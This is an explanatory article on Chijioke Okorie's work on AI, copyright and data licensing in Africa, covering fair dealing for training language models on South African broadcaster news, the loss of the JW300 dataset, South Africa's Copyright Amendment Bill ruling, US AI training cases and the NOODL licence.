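# Chijioke Okorie on how AI regulation and policy should serve African interests

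## Who is Chijioke Okorie, and what problem is she working on?

Chijioke Okorie is a Nigerian-trained lawyer and an associate professor at the University of Pretoria, in South Africa. She works on artificial intelligence and intellectual property, the branch of law that includes copyright, patents and trade marks. She argues that AI policy in Africa must settle who may use African data, on what terms and for whose benefit. She thinks intellectual property law is central to answering these questions, and that Africans should work out their own answers instead of importing them.

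Most of her examples come from natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that translate, classify or otherwise handle human language. These systems learn from text and speech, and somebody usually holds rights in that training data. Developers working in English can normally do without any one source, but many African languages have only a few sizeable sources, so one owner's refusal can stop a project.

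### From music copyright to data

Okorie took her first law degree at Nnamdi Azikiwe University in Awka and qualified as an advocate in Nigeria in 2006. She was a senior associate at a commercial law firm in Lagos before she moved into research, according to *Chijioke Okorie*, a profile from the Open African Innovation Research network (Open AIR). She came to intellectual property through music. Her siblings are Afrobeat musicians for whom artists' rights are a current concern, according to the University of Pretoria's *‘If you don’t ask, the answer will always be no’* (2024). After a master's degree in internet law at Strathclyde, in Glasgow, she completed a doctorate in intellectual property and competition law at the University of Cape Town. Her thesis examined how copyright and competition law apply to African music businesses that give away some or all of their service. She then wrote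 a book on music platforms.

AI raises similar issues. Streaming platforms and AI developers both depend on large collections of works that other people made, and disputes in both industries are about who needs permission and who gets paid. Okorie also covers Africa for The IPKat, a widely read blog on intellectual property, and advises governments and companies through her consultancy, Penguide Advisory.

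In late 2022 she founded the Data Science Law Lab at Pretoria, a research group that studies how law affects the collection and use of data across Africa. She often works with Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the same university. His research group builds language tools and has run into many of the legal problems she writes about.

Meta, which owns Facebook, provided $50,000 for 14 months of work on policy dialogues about AI and data science from an African perspective. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, came to Pretoria for one in March 2024. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, awarded up to $50,000 to design a new data licence. The University of Pretoria's *Data Futures Lab welcomes 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024) lists the project as one of five that Mozilla chose from more than 250 applications. The project led to the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence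 (NOODL), whose conditions vary with the user's location and development context.

The largest grant, worth almost CAD 750,000, came from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research in developing countries. It supports a project on AI and intellectual property that runs from 2025 to 2028, and was made under a programme the IDRC shares with the British foreign ministry. According to the University of Ottawa's *Unlocking AI's potential*, the grant pays for policy handbooks, regulatory guides, model reforms, and studies of how intellectual property rules affect African AI products in health, agriculture and climate. It also helps train younger researchers. Okorie leads the project with Tesh Dagne of York University in Toronto, which receives $167,000 of the grant, according to York's *York joins global research effort on innovation in Africa* (2025).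 A first report, on ten African countries, appeared in March 2026. When the university announced the award, Okorie told IT-Online, a South African technology news site, that "Africa must define its own AI-IP policy narrative".

### Why so many languages have so little data

Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, nearly a third of the world's total. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) rates 88% of them "severely underrepresented" or worse in language technology. Researchers call such languages low-resource because they have little digital text or speech for building AI, even if many people speak them.

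The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) compares the size of several Wikipedias, a standard source of training text, with the number of people who speak each language. The counts date from May 2020, and the last column divides one figure by the other.

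| Language | Wikipedia articles | Speakers | Speakers per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,087,118 | 1,268 million | about 210 |
| Afrikaans | 91,002 | 17.5 million | about 190 |
| Yoruba | 32,572 | 39.8 million | about 1,200 |
| Kiswahili | 59,038 | 98.3 million | about 1,700 |
| Zulu | 2,219 | 27.8 million | about 12,500 |
| Igbo | 1,487 | 27 million | about 18,200 |
| Luo | 0 | 4.2 million | no articles |

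In the table, Afrikaans had slightly more articles per speaker than English, while Zulu, which is from the same country and has more speakers, had about one sixty-fifth as many. Geography can't explain this gap, which fits better with the causes Okorie (2025) lists in *The fair dealing/fair use landscape for artificial intelligence innovation and computational research*: the legacy of colonial rule, the unequal use of languages in business and public life, and the location and mother tongues of the people who build AI. Unlike Zulu, Afrikaans was a language of government in South Africa for most of the twentieth century.

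Nekoto and colleagues describe some of the causes. Colonial governments jailed authors for writing novels in their own languages. Many languages lacked keyboards that could type them. With little to read online, fewer people looked for text in those languages, so writers had less reason to produce it. Trained researchers were also scarce. In 2018, African institutions accounted for five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main NLP conferences.

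Some text and speech does exist, much of it held by organisations that own the rights. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists news outlets among the available sources, including the BBC, which publishes in ten African languages, and Voice of Nigeria. Okorie focuses mainly on national public broadcasters, because South African and Nigerian law requires them to carry local content, including content in local languages.

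Copyright only partly explains the shortage, however. A change in the law could open a broadcaster's archive, but it would not produce new articles in Luo or supply skilled people. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, describes a decade of explosive growth in research on low-resource languages and warns that the experts who can judge the resulting systems are now badly overstretched.

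### From a text to a model, and where copyright applies

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive legal rights, including the rights to copy, adapt, publish and broadcast it. A licence is the owner's permission to do one or more of those things, often with conditions. A copyright exception is a rule that allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission.

Turning raw material into a working model takes several steps, and copyright can matter at each of them.

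1. Somebody writes an article or records a speaker. If the work is original and exists in a material form, copyright protects it from that moment. The standard of originality is low in both South Africa and Nigeria, where courts look mainly for independent effort. With speech, the owner is whoever made the recording, as *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* points out. The person whose voice is on it does not get that right merely by speaking.
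2. A curator gathers the material, cleans it and splits it into sentences. For a translation system the curator also pairs each sentence with its counterpart in another language. All of this involves making copies.
3. Annotators add labels. They might mark each word as a noun or a verb, or mark "Pretoria" as the name of a place. The result is an annotated dataset. Labelling can count as adapting the work. van Gassen (2026), in *Open but Incompatible*, notes that a licence with a "no derivatives" clause rules out annotation, and even tokenisation, which is the routine step of cutting text into the small units that a model processes. The labels may also attract rights of their own, which raises the question of who owns them.
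4. Developers train a model on the dataset. To learn translation, the model produces an output for a sentence, a program measures how far that output is from the human translation, and the program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. It does this over and over. People who know both languages check the results, and the team may then publish the model and the dataset. Publishing the dataset can mean republishing the texts inside it.

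A researcher who wants to use material in a way that copyright reserves for its owner needs either a licence or an exception. Asking for a licence can be slow, and the owner may want something in return. When Marivate's group sought news material from South Africa's public broadcaster, the broadcaster required a licence for access. Okorie argues that public research institutions should not need a licence for this kind of material because the fair dealing exception, which allows fair uses for purposes such as research, already covers them.

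### JW300

The best-known African case of a missing licence concerns JW300, a collection of religious texts in 343 languages. Agić and Vulić, in *JW300*, describe copying articles from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly from the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, and matching them sentence by sentence across languages. Later accounts often call the contents biblical translations, which is not quite right. The collection came to 109 million sentences. Because the same articles appeared in so many languages, it supplied matched text for language pairs that had almost none.

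Masakhane, a grassroots online community of African NLP researchers, built on JW300. It set no entry requirements and taught newcomers to train translation models on free computing services. Within about a year it had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. By Okorie's count, its members developed 45 models that translated English into 32 African languages. They trained most of the models on JW300 but also used other sources.

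Nekoto and colleagues tested those models outside religious writing by having eleven volunteers correct 707 machine translations in ten days, most of them from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference text. The Nigerian Pidgin model scored 23 on text from JW300 but only 3 on the survey, even though the survey's reference text was the model's own output, corrected by a volunteer. The Yoruba model's score rose from 39 to 86, but in general the JW300 scores overstated how well the models handled other text. So JW300 was a narrow resource, but for many of these languages it was one of very few large ones, and it let people with no formal research training build a first system for their own language.

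Its legal basis was weak from the start. The poster by Agić and Vulić gives the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish". The letters refer to a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that requires credit, bars commercial use and requires people to share adaptations on the same terms. The "-ish" is a problem because only the copyright owner can grant such a licence, and the owner here was the Jehovah's Witnesses organisation.

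African researchers had reason to worry about copyright well before this dispute. *AI4D -- African Language Program* (2021), an account of a scheme that invited nine teams to build African language datasets, includes plans for copyright guidelines for people who collect text online. In 2023 a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi found in a legal audit that the Jehovah's Witnesses' website prohibited text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. Masakhane asked the organisation for permission, but it refused. Masakhane and other African researchers stopped using the collection of texts from the website, and OPUS, the online library of translated texts that had carried it, took it down. Masakhane turned to data that communities produce themselves.

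Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright, Innovation*, say that the loss had a major impact on NLP for African languages. They describe the owner as removing the dataset from the public domain, but this is imprecise because the texts had been under copyright all along. The researchers lost a source that they had treated as open. It is less clear whether the law required them to stop using it. If a copyright exception applied, they would not have needed the owner's permission under copyright law, but the website's terms might still have bound them as a contract. Okorie's fair dealing paper does not settle the point because it concentrates on material held by public bodies.

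JW300 was an unusually large loss, but uncertain rights are common in the field. Van Gassen audited more than twenty families of datasets and found that one, WAXAL, was described as openly licensed, which conflicted with the description on its download page. In another, the Congolese Radio Corpus, 402 of the 405 source links no longer worked. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Gordon and Madekufamba (2026) used records that Okorie's Lab had compiled on 249 African NLP projects, and report that the copyright status and licence terms of many datasets remain unclear.

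Okorie thinks easier access for researchers would solve only part of the problem. People who speak a language may give recordings to a project for free, and a company may then use the dataset to build a product and sell it to them. Copyright does little to help those speakers if the rights belong to whoever made the recordings. Okorie wants researchers to have more freedom to use protected material, and communities to have more say over how others use theirs. These aims can conflict, because a rule that lets a university use a broadcaster's archive without permission could also let someone use a community's recordings without permission.

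## Can African researchers train AI on copyrighted material without a licence?

In her September 2025 paper on fair dealing, Okorie argues that researchers at public institutions in South Africa and Nigeria may train language models on public broadcasters' news without a licence, because copyright law in both countries already allows it. No court in either country has decided the question.

### The SABC's offer

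In her test case, Marivate's group at Pretoria, Data Science for Social Impact, spent several years asking the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC) for permission to use text, audio and video from its news website. The group wanted to build models that sort news by topic, translate it, pick out names and label parts of speech.

At a conference in Pretoria in January 2023, a former SABC board member suggested why the broadcaster had held back. He said it got 80% of its revenue from commercial sources and only 3% from the state, so staff might worry about getting into trouble for giving away something the SABC could sell later.

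The group sent a written proposal that April. According to the researchers, the SABC then offered a free, non-exclusive licence that they could not transfer or sub-license. The SABC would keep its rights in the news itself. It also wanted to own any translations made with the group's tools, and any annotated datasets that could be sold.

So the obstacle was the licence's conditions on ownership and sharing, not the fee. The group had planned to release its datasets and models for other researchers, which would be difficult if the broadcaster owned the datasets and the licence forbade passing anything on. The SABC's terms would also have reversed the usual rule on ownership. Okorie points out that an annotated dataset can have its own copyright, since both countries protect compilations of data. That copyright normally belongs to the people who labelled the data, or sometimes to whoever employed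 or commissioned them, even if making the dataset infringed someone else's copyright.

Okorie is connected to this dispute. Marivate, who leads the group, commented on her paper before publication, and a project on the right to research in copyright helped fund it.

### What the two statutes allow

Okorie accepts that the group would need the SABC's permission to copy and label its news unless an exception applies.

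Under fair dealing, a court first asks whether the use served a purpose that the statute recognises, and then whether the use was fair. Under fair use, the approach best known from American law, any purpose can qualify, so the court asks only whether the use was fair. South Africa's Copyright Amendment Bill would move the country from fair dealing to fair use.

| | South Africa, 1978 Act | Nigeria, 2022 Act | South Africa, proposed fair use |
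|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Closed list: research or private study, personal or private use, criticism or review, news reporting | 18 listed, with "such as" leaving room for others | List of examples, with room for others |
| Research | Any research | Non-commercial research only | Any research |
| Fairness factors | None in the Act, so courts choose | Four in the Act, and courts may add others | Four in the Bill, and courts may add others |

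Nigeria still uses the term "fair dealing", but Okorie notes that its law now works much like fair use. The current law is stricter on research than the Act it replaced, which allowed research of any kind.

The South African wording adds further limits. Miggels (2025), in *The Implementation of the Fair Use Exception into South African Copyright Law*, quotes the main provision, section 12(1), which requires a person to use the work "solely" for the permitted purpose and only as far as reasonably necessary. The research must also be that person's own. These limits matter once the group wants to share its data with others.

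### Does building a model count as research?

South African and Nigerian courts have considered fair dealing for news reporting and for criticism, but never for research. In the main South African case, from 2016, Media24 had copied from seven articles by Moneyweb, a competitor in financial news. The high court said that fairness was elastic and depended on the facts. In another case that year, film-makers who had screened a documentary belonging to the SABC claimed purposes such as criticism and news reporting, which the court called "patently a sham". Okorie concludes that judges look for a genuine purpose, and she thinks a university project with a written research plan has one.

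She turns to Canada for the meaning of "research". In *CCH v Law Society* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a law library could copy material for lawyers, and that their work for paying clients counted as research. In *SOCAN v Bell* (2012), it held that people who listened to short previews of songs before buying them were also doing research.

This part of Okorie's argument looks safe, because designing and testing a translation model at a university is research in the ordinary sense. She hardly needs the Canadian rulings to show that. Her argument about fairness depends on them more, but their facts are less similar to those of NLP research. The Canadian library made copies on request, and the music service streamed previews that customers did not keep. An NLP group copies whole articles, stores and labels them, and may then publish the result.

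Canadian rulings also do not bind African courts. South Africa's Constitutional Court has warned that "transplants require careful management". Nigerian courts may give foreign decisions more weight when they have none of their own, and Okorie expects them to do so on this question.

### Is the use fair?

Okorie ranks four factors by how much they should matter for NLP research: the purpose of the use, its effect on the market, the nature of the work and the amount used. She thinks all four favour the researchers.

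**Purpose.** The group works at a public university, does not seek a profit and wants to support languages that have little data. Nobody would use an annotated, machine-readable copy as a substitute for reading or watching the news. Okorie also calls the use transformative, an American legal term for giving copied material a new purpose, because the model learns patterns from the text to produce something different. She adds that developers can strengthen their position by how they design the model. The US Copyright Office has suggested in a non-binding report that it counts in favour of fair use if developers take measures to stop a model from producing infringing output.

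**Market effect.** A model can harm the market for a work by producing a direct replacement for it or by filling the market with similar material. Okorie sees no such harm here, because the datasets do not compete with broadcasts. Lost licence fees are a more serious problem for her argument. If AI developers will pay for news archives, the broadcaster might lose a sale each time a researcher copies for free.

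She replies that the law requires the SABC, as a public broadcaster, to make its content available to the public, so it could not charge the public for this kind of service. Even if a licensing market exists, she argues, a public broadcaster should not exploit it "to the detriment of research, transformation and decolonisation".

This is a good argument about how the SABC ought to behave, but a weaker one about what the law requires. A duty to make programmes available to the public does not obviously include supplying them in bulk for free. Her reply also does little to address the broadcaster's finances. The SABC gets 3% of its revenue from the state, so it has reason to protect any new source of income. She could answer this better by pointing to the SABC's offer. It was willing to charge these researchers nothing, so it stood to lose no fee from them, only a claim on datasets that other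 people had made.

According to the proposal, the research will help automate news production, which could weaken the case for fair dealing. Okorie treats this as a benefit to the SABC, but a competitor could use the same models to produce news in Zulu or Sesotho more cheaply. She accepts that serious market harm could defeat a fair dealing defence by itself, so the defence could depend heavily on who may use the finished models.

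**Nature of the work.** News is largely factual, and copying factual works is generally easier to justify than copying creative ones. Okorie adds that material in African languages should circulate widely. She also argues that news on a website has not really been published for NLP purposes until somebody converts it into a form machines can process. This last argument is strained, and later in the paper she treats the same news as published, but her argument about factual material is enough without it.

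**Amount used.** The researchers would copy whole articles, which normally counts against a user. Okorie thinks the quantity should matter little, because researchers need the full text to tell which parts are useful, and the model does not use the articles for their expression. That is a reason to give this factor less weight, but her further claim that the amount taken from each work is small is harder to accept, because the Moneyweb court compared the copy with the original one article at a time. A court could well count this factor against the researchers and still find in their favour overall.

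Okorie also considers whether the researchers had an alternative, and says South Africa's local languages don't have enough suitable copyright-free material. This fits with how much the loss of JW300 hurt the field.

She concludes that the training would be fair dealing in both countries, and recommends three safeguards:

- Researchers should credit the source of their training data. In Nigeria this has decided a case about news reporting, when a magazine lost after it printed a photographer's pictures of the civil war without naming him or his book.
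- They should license their datasets and models for non-commercial research.
- They should warn users about how accurate the results are and about the limits on reusing the underlying data.

### Recordings, sharing and commercial developers

Her conclusion is broader than her own account of the South African statute supports. In her summary, the Act's research exception covers text, music, art, broadcasts and published editions, but not films or sound recordings, which people may use only for criticism, review or news reporting. Miggels reads the Act similarly. Yet the Pretoria group asked for audio and video as well as text, and Okorie classes the SABC's audio as sound recordings and its video as films.

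She could reply that the list includes broadcasts. But she also describes a broadcast as a bundle of other works, so permission to use it may not cover the recordings inside it. South African law is therefore least helpful with recorded speech, which researchers particularly need for languages that people speak much more than they write.

The group's plan to publish its datasets causes another difficulty, because Okorie's reasoning works best for copies that stay inside the university. Section 12(1) protects a person's own research, and it is doubtful that this includes giving other people copies of SABC articles for theirs. Her second safeguard helps only in part, because the researchers can license their own labels but not the SABC's underlying articles. Anyone who downloads the dataset would need a separate legal basis for using the articles. The proposal also promised a "permissive licence".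 Okorie takes this to mean one that limits the data to research, although people who share data usually use the term for licences that also allow commercial use.

The argument offers little help to commercial developers. Okorie expects a Nigerian court to reject commercial research before considering fairness. In South Africa, such research could pass the first step, but the profit motive would count against it when the court considers fairness. A Lagos start-up that wants to train AI on the Nigerian Television Authority's archive would probably still need a licence.

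Other African scholars want to change the law for this reason. Odeh (2025), in *Copyright in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, finds Nigeria's current exceptions too restrictive for training AI and proposes a text and data mining exception limited to specific users and kinds of copying. Miggels thinks most AI training falls outside South African fair dealing and argues for fair use instead, but accepts that a system built for research might qualify as fair dealing, which is the case Okorie is defending. They disagree mainly about whether an exception for researchers is enough.

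### The Copyright Amendment Bill

When Okorie wrote, the Bill was before South Africa's Constitutional Court. Parliament first passed it in March 2019. President Cyril Ramaphosa sent it back in 2020 because he doubted it was constitutional, and in October 2024 he referred a revised version to the court.

On 26 June 2026, the Constitutional Court upheld the fair use clause and most of the other exceptions, according to its *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026). The majority struck down five subsections on copying for education, holding that they arbitrarily deprived copyright owners of property and made them bear a cost that the state should bear. One judge, Steven Majiedt, would have upheld these subsections too.

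The president cannot sign the Bill because of those five subsections. Myburgh (2026) explains in *Amendment of the amendment of the Copyright Amendment Bill?* that Parliament may repair or remove them, but could also reject the whole Bill. Broughton (2026) reports in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* that in late October the head of Blind SA, which campaigns for blind readers, was still waiting for the trade minister to decide what to put before Parliament. The judgment did not change the existing law, as the music rights organisation SAMRO (2026) told its members, so South African researchers must still rely on fair dealing under the 1978 Act.

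Okorie predicted that the fair use clause would strengthen her argument. This still looks right for university research, because the clause names research as a purpose. The judges also preferred a flexible standard to the closed list in the present Act, according to *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026). They recognised that excessive copyright control can hold back the production of knowledge.

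But they saved the clause by reading it narrowly. Adams & Adams, a law firm that represented an outside party in the case, reads the ruling to mean that courts must always consider whether a use replaces the original in the market, and that the words "such as" do not let in every purpose (*Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling*, 2026). The firm concludes that the clause cannot cover mass copying for commercial AI systems whose output competes with the works they learned from. A non-commercial university project does not fit that description, but the firm notes that neither the Act nor the Bill contains an exception for text and data mining, so even a university would have to win its case on the general clause.

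The judgment's starting point may hurt Okorie's argument more. Canada's Supreme Court reads "research" generously because it regards exceptions as users' rights. The Constitutional Court treated copyright as property, and exceptions as limits on that property that need justification. A South African judge who starts from that view may be less willing to follow *CCH* and *SOCAN*. The SABC's public status helps Okorie here, since the majority was worried about private authors paying for a public service. But the SABC could use the same reasoning to argue that the state should fund language research itself, instead of leaving the cost to a broadcaster it barely supports.

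### The American cases

Okorie cites two 2025 rulings on AI training from American trial courts. American decisions can persuade African judges but do not bind them, and these are among the few rulings anywhere on the subject.

In *Thomson Reuters v Ross*, a start-up called Ross built a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it and based many of their questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. Okorie uses the case to support her ranking, because the judge gave most weight to purpose and market effect, and as an example of a product that competes directly with its source.

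An appeal court upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

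Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks it threatens the makers of generative systems, which produce new text or images. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Before the decision, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out that Ross differed from companies such as OpenAI and Meta because its system was not generative and the company competed more directly with the owner of the material.

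The result is consistent with Okorie's position, since the Pretoria group is neither a business nor a competitor of the SABC. But it weakens her supporting suggestion that courts may be more sympathetic to copying for training than to what the model later produces. Ross's search engine showed users only passages from judges' opinions, which had no copyright, and Ross still lost because of what it had copied for training.

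The other case, *Bartz v Anthropic*, is more favourable to Okorie. Authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for training on their books, and the judge called the training "quintessentially transformative", a passage Okorie relies on. The same judge also ruled that fair use did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books, and the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims. Because the case settled, no appeal court reviewed the finding on training, so Okorie can cite it only as one trial judge's view. The piracy ruling is a greater risk for researchers who take their text from unofficial copies than for the Pretoria group, because the SABC puts its news on a public website.

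## On what terms should African datasets be shared?

Researchers who record speakers or label text themselves usually hold rights in the resulting data, so they have to decide who may use it and what to ask for in return. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Okorie and Marivate (2024) argue that open sharing helped African language research grow, but that uniform open licences can take decisions away from the people who supply the data.

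They have good evidence that openness helped. Masakhane shared its data and code and grew into a network of more than 2,000 researchers. People have downloaded KenCorpus, a collection of Kenyan language data, more than 500,000 times. But the authors also quote an Igbo saying that it is easy to say "bring, bring" when the things come out of someone else's bag. Researchers, broadcasters, companies and volunteers who donate their voices want different things from the same data, so a single set of terms can't suit them all.

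### Three Creative Commons licences

Creative Commons is a non-profit that publishes free, standard licences. An owner attaches one to a dataset, and anyone who follows its conditions may use the data without asking. Okorie and Marivate object to three of them.

With CC0, the owner gives up copyright and database rights as far as the law allows. Anyone may then copy, change or sell the data without saying where it came from, and the contributors lose any say in how it is used.

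CC BY-SA permits commercial use but requires users to credit the source and publish any adapted version on the same terms. The MakerereNLP project chose it for text and speech from Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya, some of which was recorded by unpaid volunteers. A company could turn those recordings into a product and charge the volunteers for it. The licence may also put companies off, because they would have to share the datasets they had paid to improve.

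The CC BY-NC licence requires credit and bars commercial use, but the owner can still sell commercial permission separately. Okorie and Marivate doubt that this works for training data, since an owner can hardly trace the data once a model has been trained on it.

Researchers often don't choose the terms themselves, because funders commonly require CC BY or CC0, as Creative Commons acknowledged in February 2026 in an account of its talks with Okorie, Marivate and others. Okorie and Marivate add that pressure to keep data attractive to business leaves licences without restrictions as the only choice. They think new contract terms could help sooner than new legislation.

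### How NOODL works

NOODL is an attempt to set such terms. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, present it as a licence that stays open to everyone but places more obligations on users with more resources. Melissa Omino directs CIPIT, an intellectual property research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The two lawyers developed the licence with African dataset creators and other researchers, and launched it in Dakar in September 2024. The "Nwulite Obodo" in the licence's name is Igbo for raising or developing a community.

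Okorie and Omino take their main argument from a 2022 ruling of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court held that copyright law could not treat blind readers as if they were in the same position as everyone else, because requiring the copyright owner's permission hurt them far more. Okorie and Omino reason that a licence offering identical terms to a Nairobi university and a global technology company has a similar defect, since only the company has the computers, staff and money to exploit the data quickly. The analogy works as a moral argument but is weaker as a legal one, because the court was deciding what the state owes people with disabilities, and a dataset owner is a private party.

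They illustrate the harm with a story about four researchers who build a labelled dataset in 20 African languages. The funder puts it under CC0, and a global company uses it for a translation tool that local schools and start-ups cannot afford. The authors drew their stories from conversations with African data scientists between 2019 and 2024, but they name no company or product. Readers can see from the story how the loss could happen, but cannot tell how often it does.

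NOODL divides users into two groups. "Developing" covers every country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, according to Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* goes through the main clauses:

- Users in developing countries may use, change and share the data without paying. They must keep the credits and put any adapted version under NOODL or a compatible licence. They may share within developing countries, and must check where a recipient is before sending material elsewhere.
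- Users outside developing countries have the same duties on credit and sharing. They must also pay a royalty or provide some other benefit, and they must do so before they use the data.

The benefit goes to the "Dataset Provider", the person or organisation that grants the licence and decides what to ask for in return. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, staff and equipment, or a role for the dataset's creators in building the product. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically, but can regain it by correcting the breach within 30 days.

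In a February 2025 talk, *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*, Omino described three tiers: CC0 terms for African developers, a Creative Commons licence for users in places such as Brazil, and negotiation for large technology companies. But the later paper has two groups of users and gives neither CC0 terms.

The sources disagree more seriously about commercial use. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may sell what they make with the data only outside Africa and other developing countries, so that communities do not buy back their own data. CIPIT gives the same rule. Tarkowski, who had help from Okorie and Omino, writes that the legal text contains no general restriction on commercial use. A Kenyan company would need to settle which account is correct before building a product for Kenyan customers.

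### An illustration: one dataset, three users

Suppose a group in western Kenya publishes 50 hours of recorded speech. A Kenyan university, a South African start-up and a large US company each want to use it to build speech-to-text software. The table is based on the assumption that each needs a licence, and it follows Okorie and Omino on commercial use.

| User | CC0 | CC BY-SA | NOODL |
|---|---|---|---|
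| Kenyan university | No conditions | Credits the source and shares any adapted dataset under CC BY-SA | Credits the source and shares any adapted dataset under NOODL, within developing countries |
| South African start-up | No conditions | Same as the university, and may sell its product anywhere | Same as the university, but may sell its product only outside Africa and other developing countries |
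| Large US company | No conditions | Same as the start-up | Gives the Kenyan group the benefit it asks for, then credits the source and shares any adapted dataset under NOODL |

Under either Creative Commons option, the US company would probably finish first and could sell its software in Kenya before the others. Omino expects such companies to try to sell to governments, which are large customers for language tools. Under NOODL, the company would first have to negotiate with the group that made the recordings, which might ask for a fee or computing time.

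The start-up, however, could sell its software in Germany but not in Johannesburg or Nairobi, where people speak the languages it works with. Okorie and Omino don't make clear whether the limit on sales also applies to the US company. If it doesn't, the US company could sell in Nairobi once it had provided the benefit, while the start-up could not. That would work against the licence's purpose, which is a good reason to hope that Tarkowski's reading is right.

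### Who has used it?

The Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence in Kenya was the first group to adopt NOODL. Its dataset is in Dholuo, also called Luo. Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025) lists 51 hours of speech from 59 people, recorded in October and November 2025 and released that December.

By April 2026, at least seven of the more than 470 datasets on Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, used the NOODL licence. Tarkowski, writing that month, undercounts in calling NOODL a single licence applied to a single dataset. Five of the seven came from one organisation, the Institute of African Digital Humanities, and several are small. The institute's Mada–French collection, for example, has 2,154 lines of text.

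The listings also suggest that providers are unsure what the licence does. NOODL requires users in rich countries to provide benefits as a condition of use, but the DhoNam information sheet says only that they "are encouraged" to form partnerships that help Dholuo speakers, for instance through scholarships or translation tools. The sheet invites users in developing countries to share what they make, while the listing forbids anyone to re-share the dataset itself.

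Other providers add restrictions that take away much of what NOODL grants. Mozilla Data Collective's *Lingala-TTS-Dataset* (2026) and *Mvele_ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (2026) both limit the data to research and ban changing it, copying it or using it for generative AI without the owner's permission. A Congolese developer who relied on NOODL for the right to adapt the data freely would find that the listing had withdrawn it. NOODL, Okorie's own licence, thus shares a problem she saw with open licences. Tarkowski quotes her as saying that many NLP researchers used open licences "without fully understanding them".

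Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) offers more than 350 clips from four radio stations in northern Uganda under NOODL, but states that the broadcasters still own the original audio. Unless the stations agreed, the licence covers only what the curators added, which is close to the mistake behind JW300.

### Can a provider enforce it?

Tarkowski's study is favourable to NOODL. Mozilla, which helped to fund the licence, commissioned the study for Open Future, a European think tank that campaigns for shared digital resources. Tarkowski still doubts that communities could make a company honour the benefit duty, and says the licence needs more examples of how the duty should work.

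A provider first has to discover that somebody has used the data. A finished speech model does not come with a list of the recordings it was trained on, and 50 hours may be a tiny part of the total. Okorie and Marivate raised this objection to CC BY-NC, and it applies equally to NOODL.

Even if a provider can prove that its data was used, the licence may not cover the model. The duty to share on the same terms applies to "Adapted Material", which CIPIT defines as material changed in a way that needs the provider's permission. An annotated copy of the recordings probably qualifies, but it is much less clear that a set of numbers adjusted during training does. The benefit duty is better designed here because it applies before use and does not depend on whether the model counts as Adapted Material.

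Okorie and Omino concede that licensors may be unable to trace people who ignore the terms, let alone sue them. They therefore argue that governments should set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's datasets. This would help, but it means giving up the hope that private contracts could govern that use sooner than legislation.

The platform offers some protection in the meantime. Mozilla Data Collective says it verifies downloaders' identities and binds them by contract, and the Mozilla Foundation has added a feature that lets providers review each request for access, so they can agree on the benefit before sharing anything. These controls are much weaker once a copy leaves the platform.

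A company may also not need to break the terms. The same platform carries Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, which includes 120 hours of Dholuo speech under CC0, though reviewers had validated only 30 of them. A developer who does not want to negotiate over DhoNam can use those recordings for free. Providers can ask for much only if their data is better or nothing similar exists. Okorie and Omino call for a better understanding of what African datasets are worth and of the bargaining power this brings, but each free alternative reduces that power.

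### Is geography a fair measure of need?

World Bank income categories are easy to look up, which suits a standard licence, but they are a rough guide to who needs help. An underfunded university in Portugal has to offer a benefit, while a rich company in a middle-income country does not. Tarkowski points out that China is exempt, although some of the world's largest AI companies are based there. CIPIT describes a five-year grace period when a country stops counting as developing, so Chinese companies would still have time to adjust if China moved into the high-income group.

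It is also unclear how the licence treats people who move abroad. Okorie and Omino speak of users "in or from" Africa and developing nations, which would include a Kenyan student in Toronto. CIPIT's definition refers to a citizen and resident of a developing country, which seems to exclude the student, though it adds that the term may extend to others. The Nairobi office of an American company raises the opposite problem, because it is in a developing country but belongs to a company from elsewhere.

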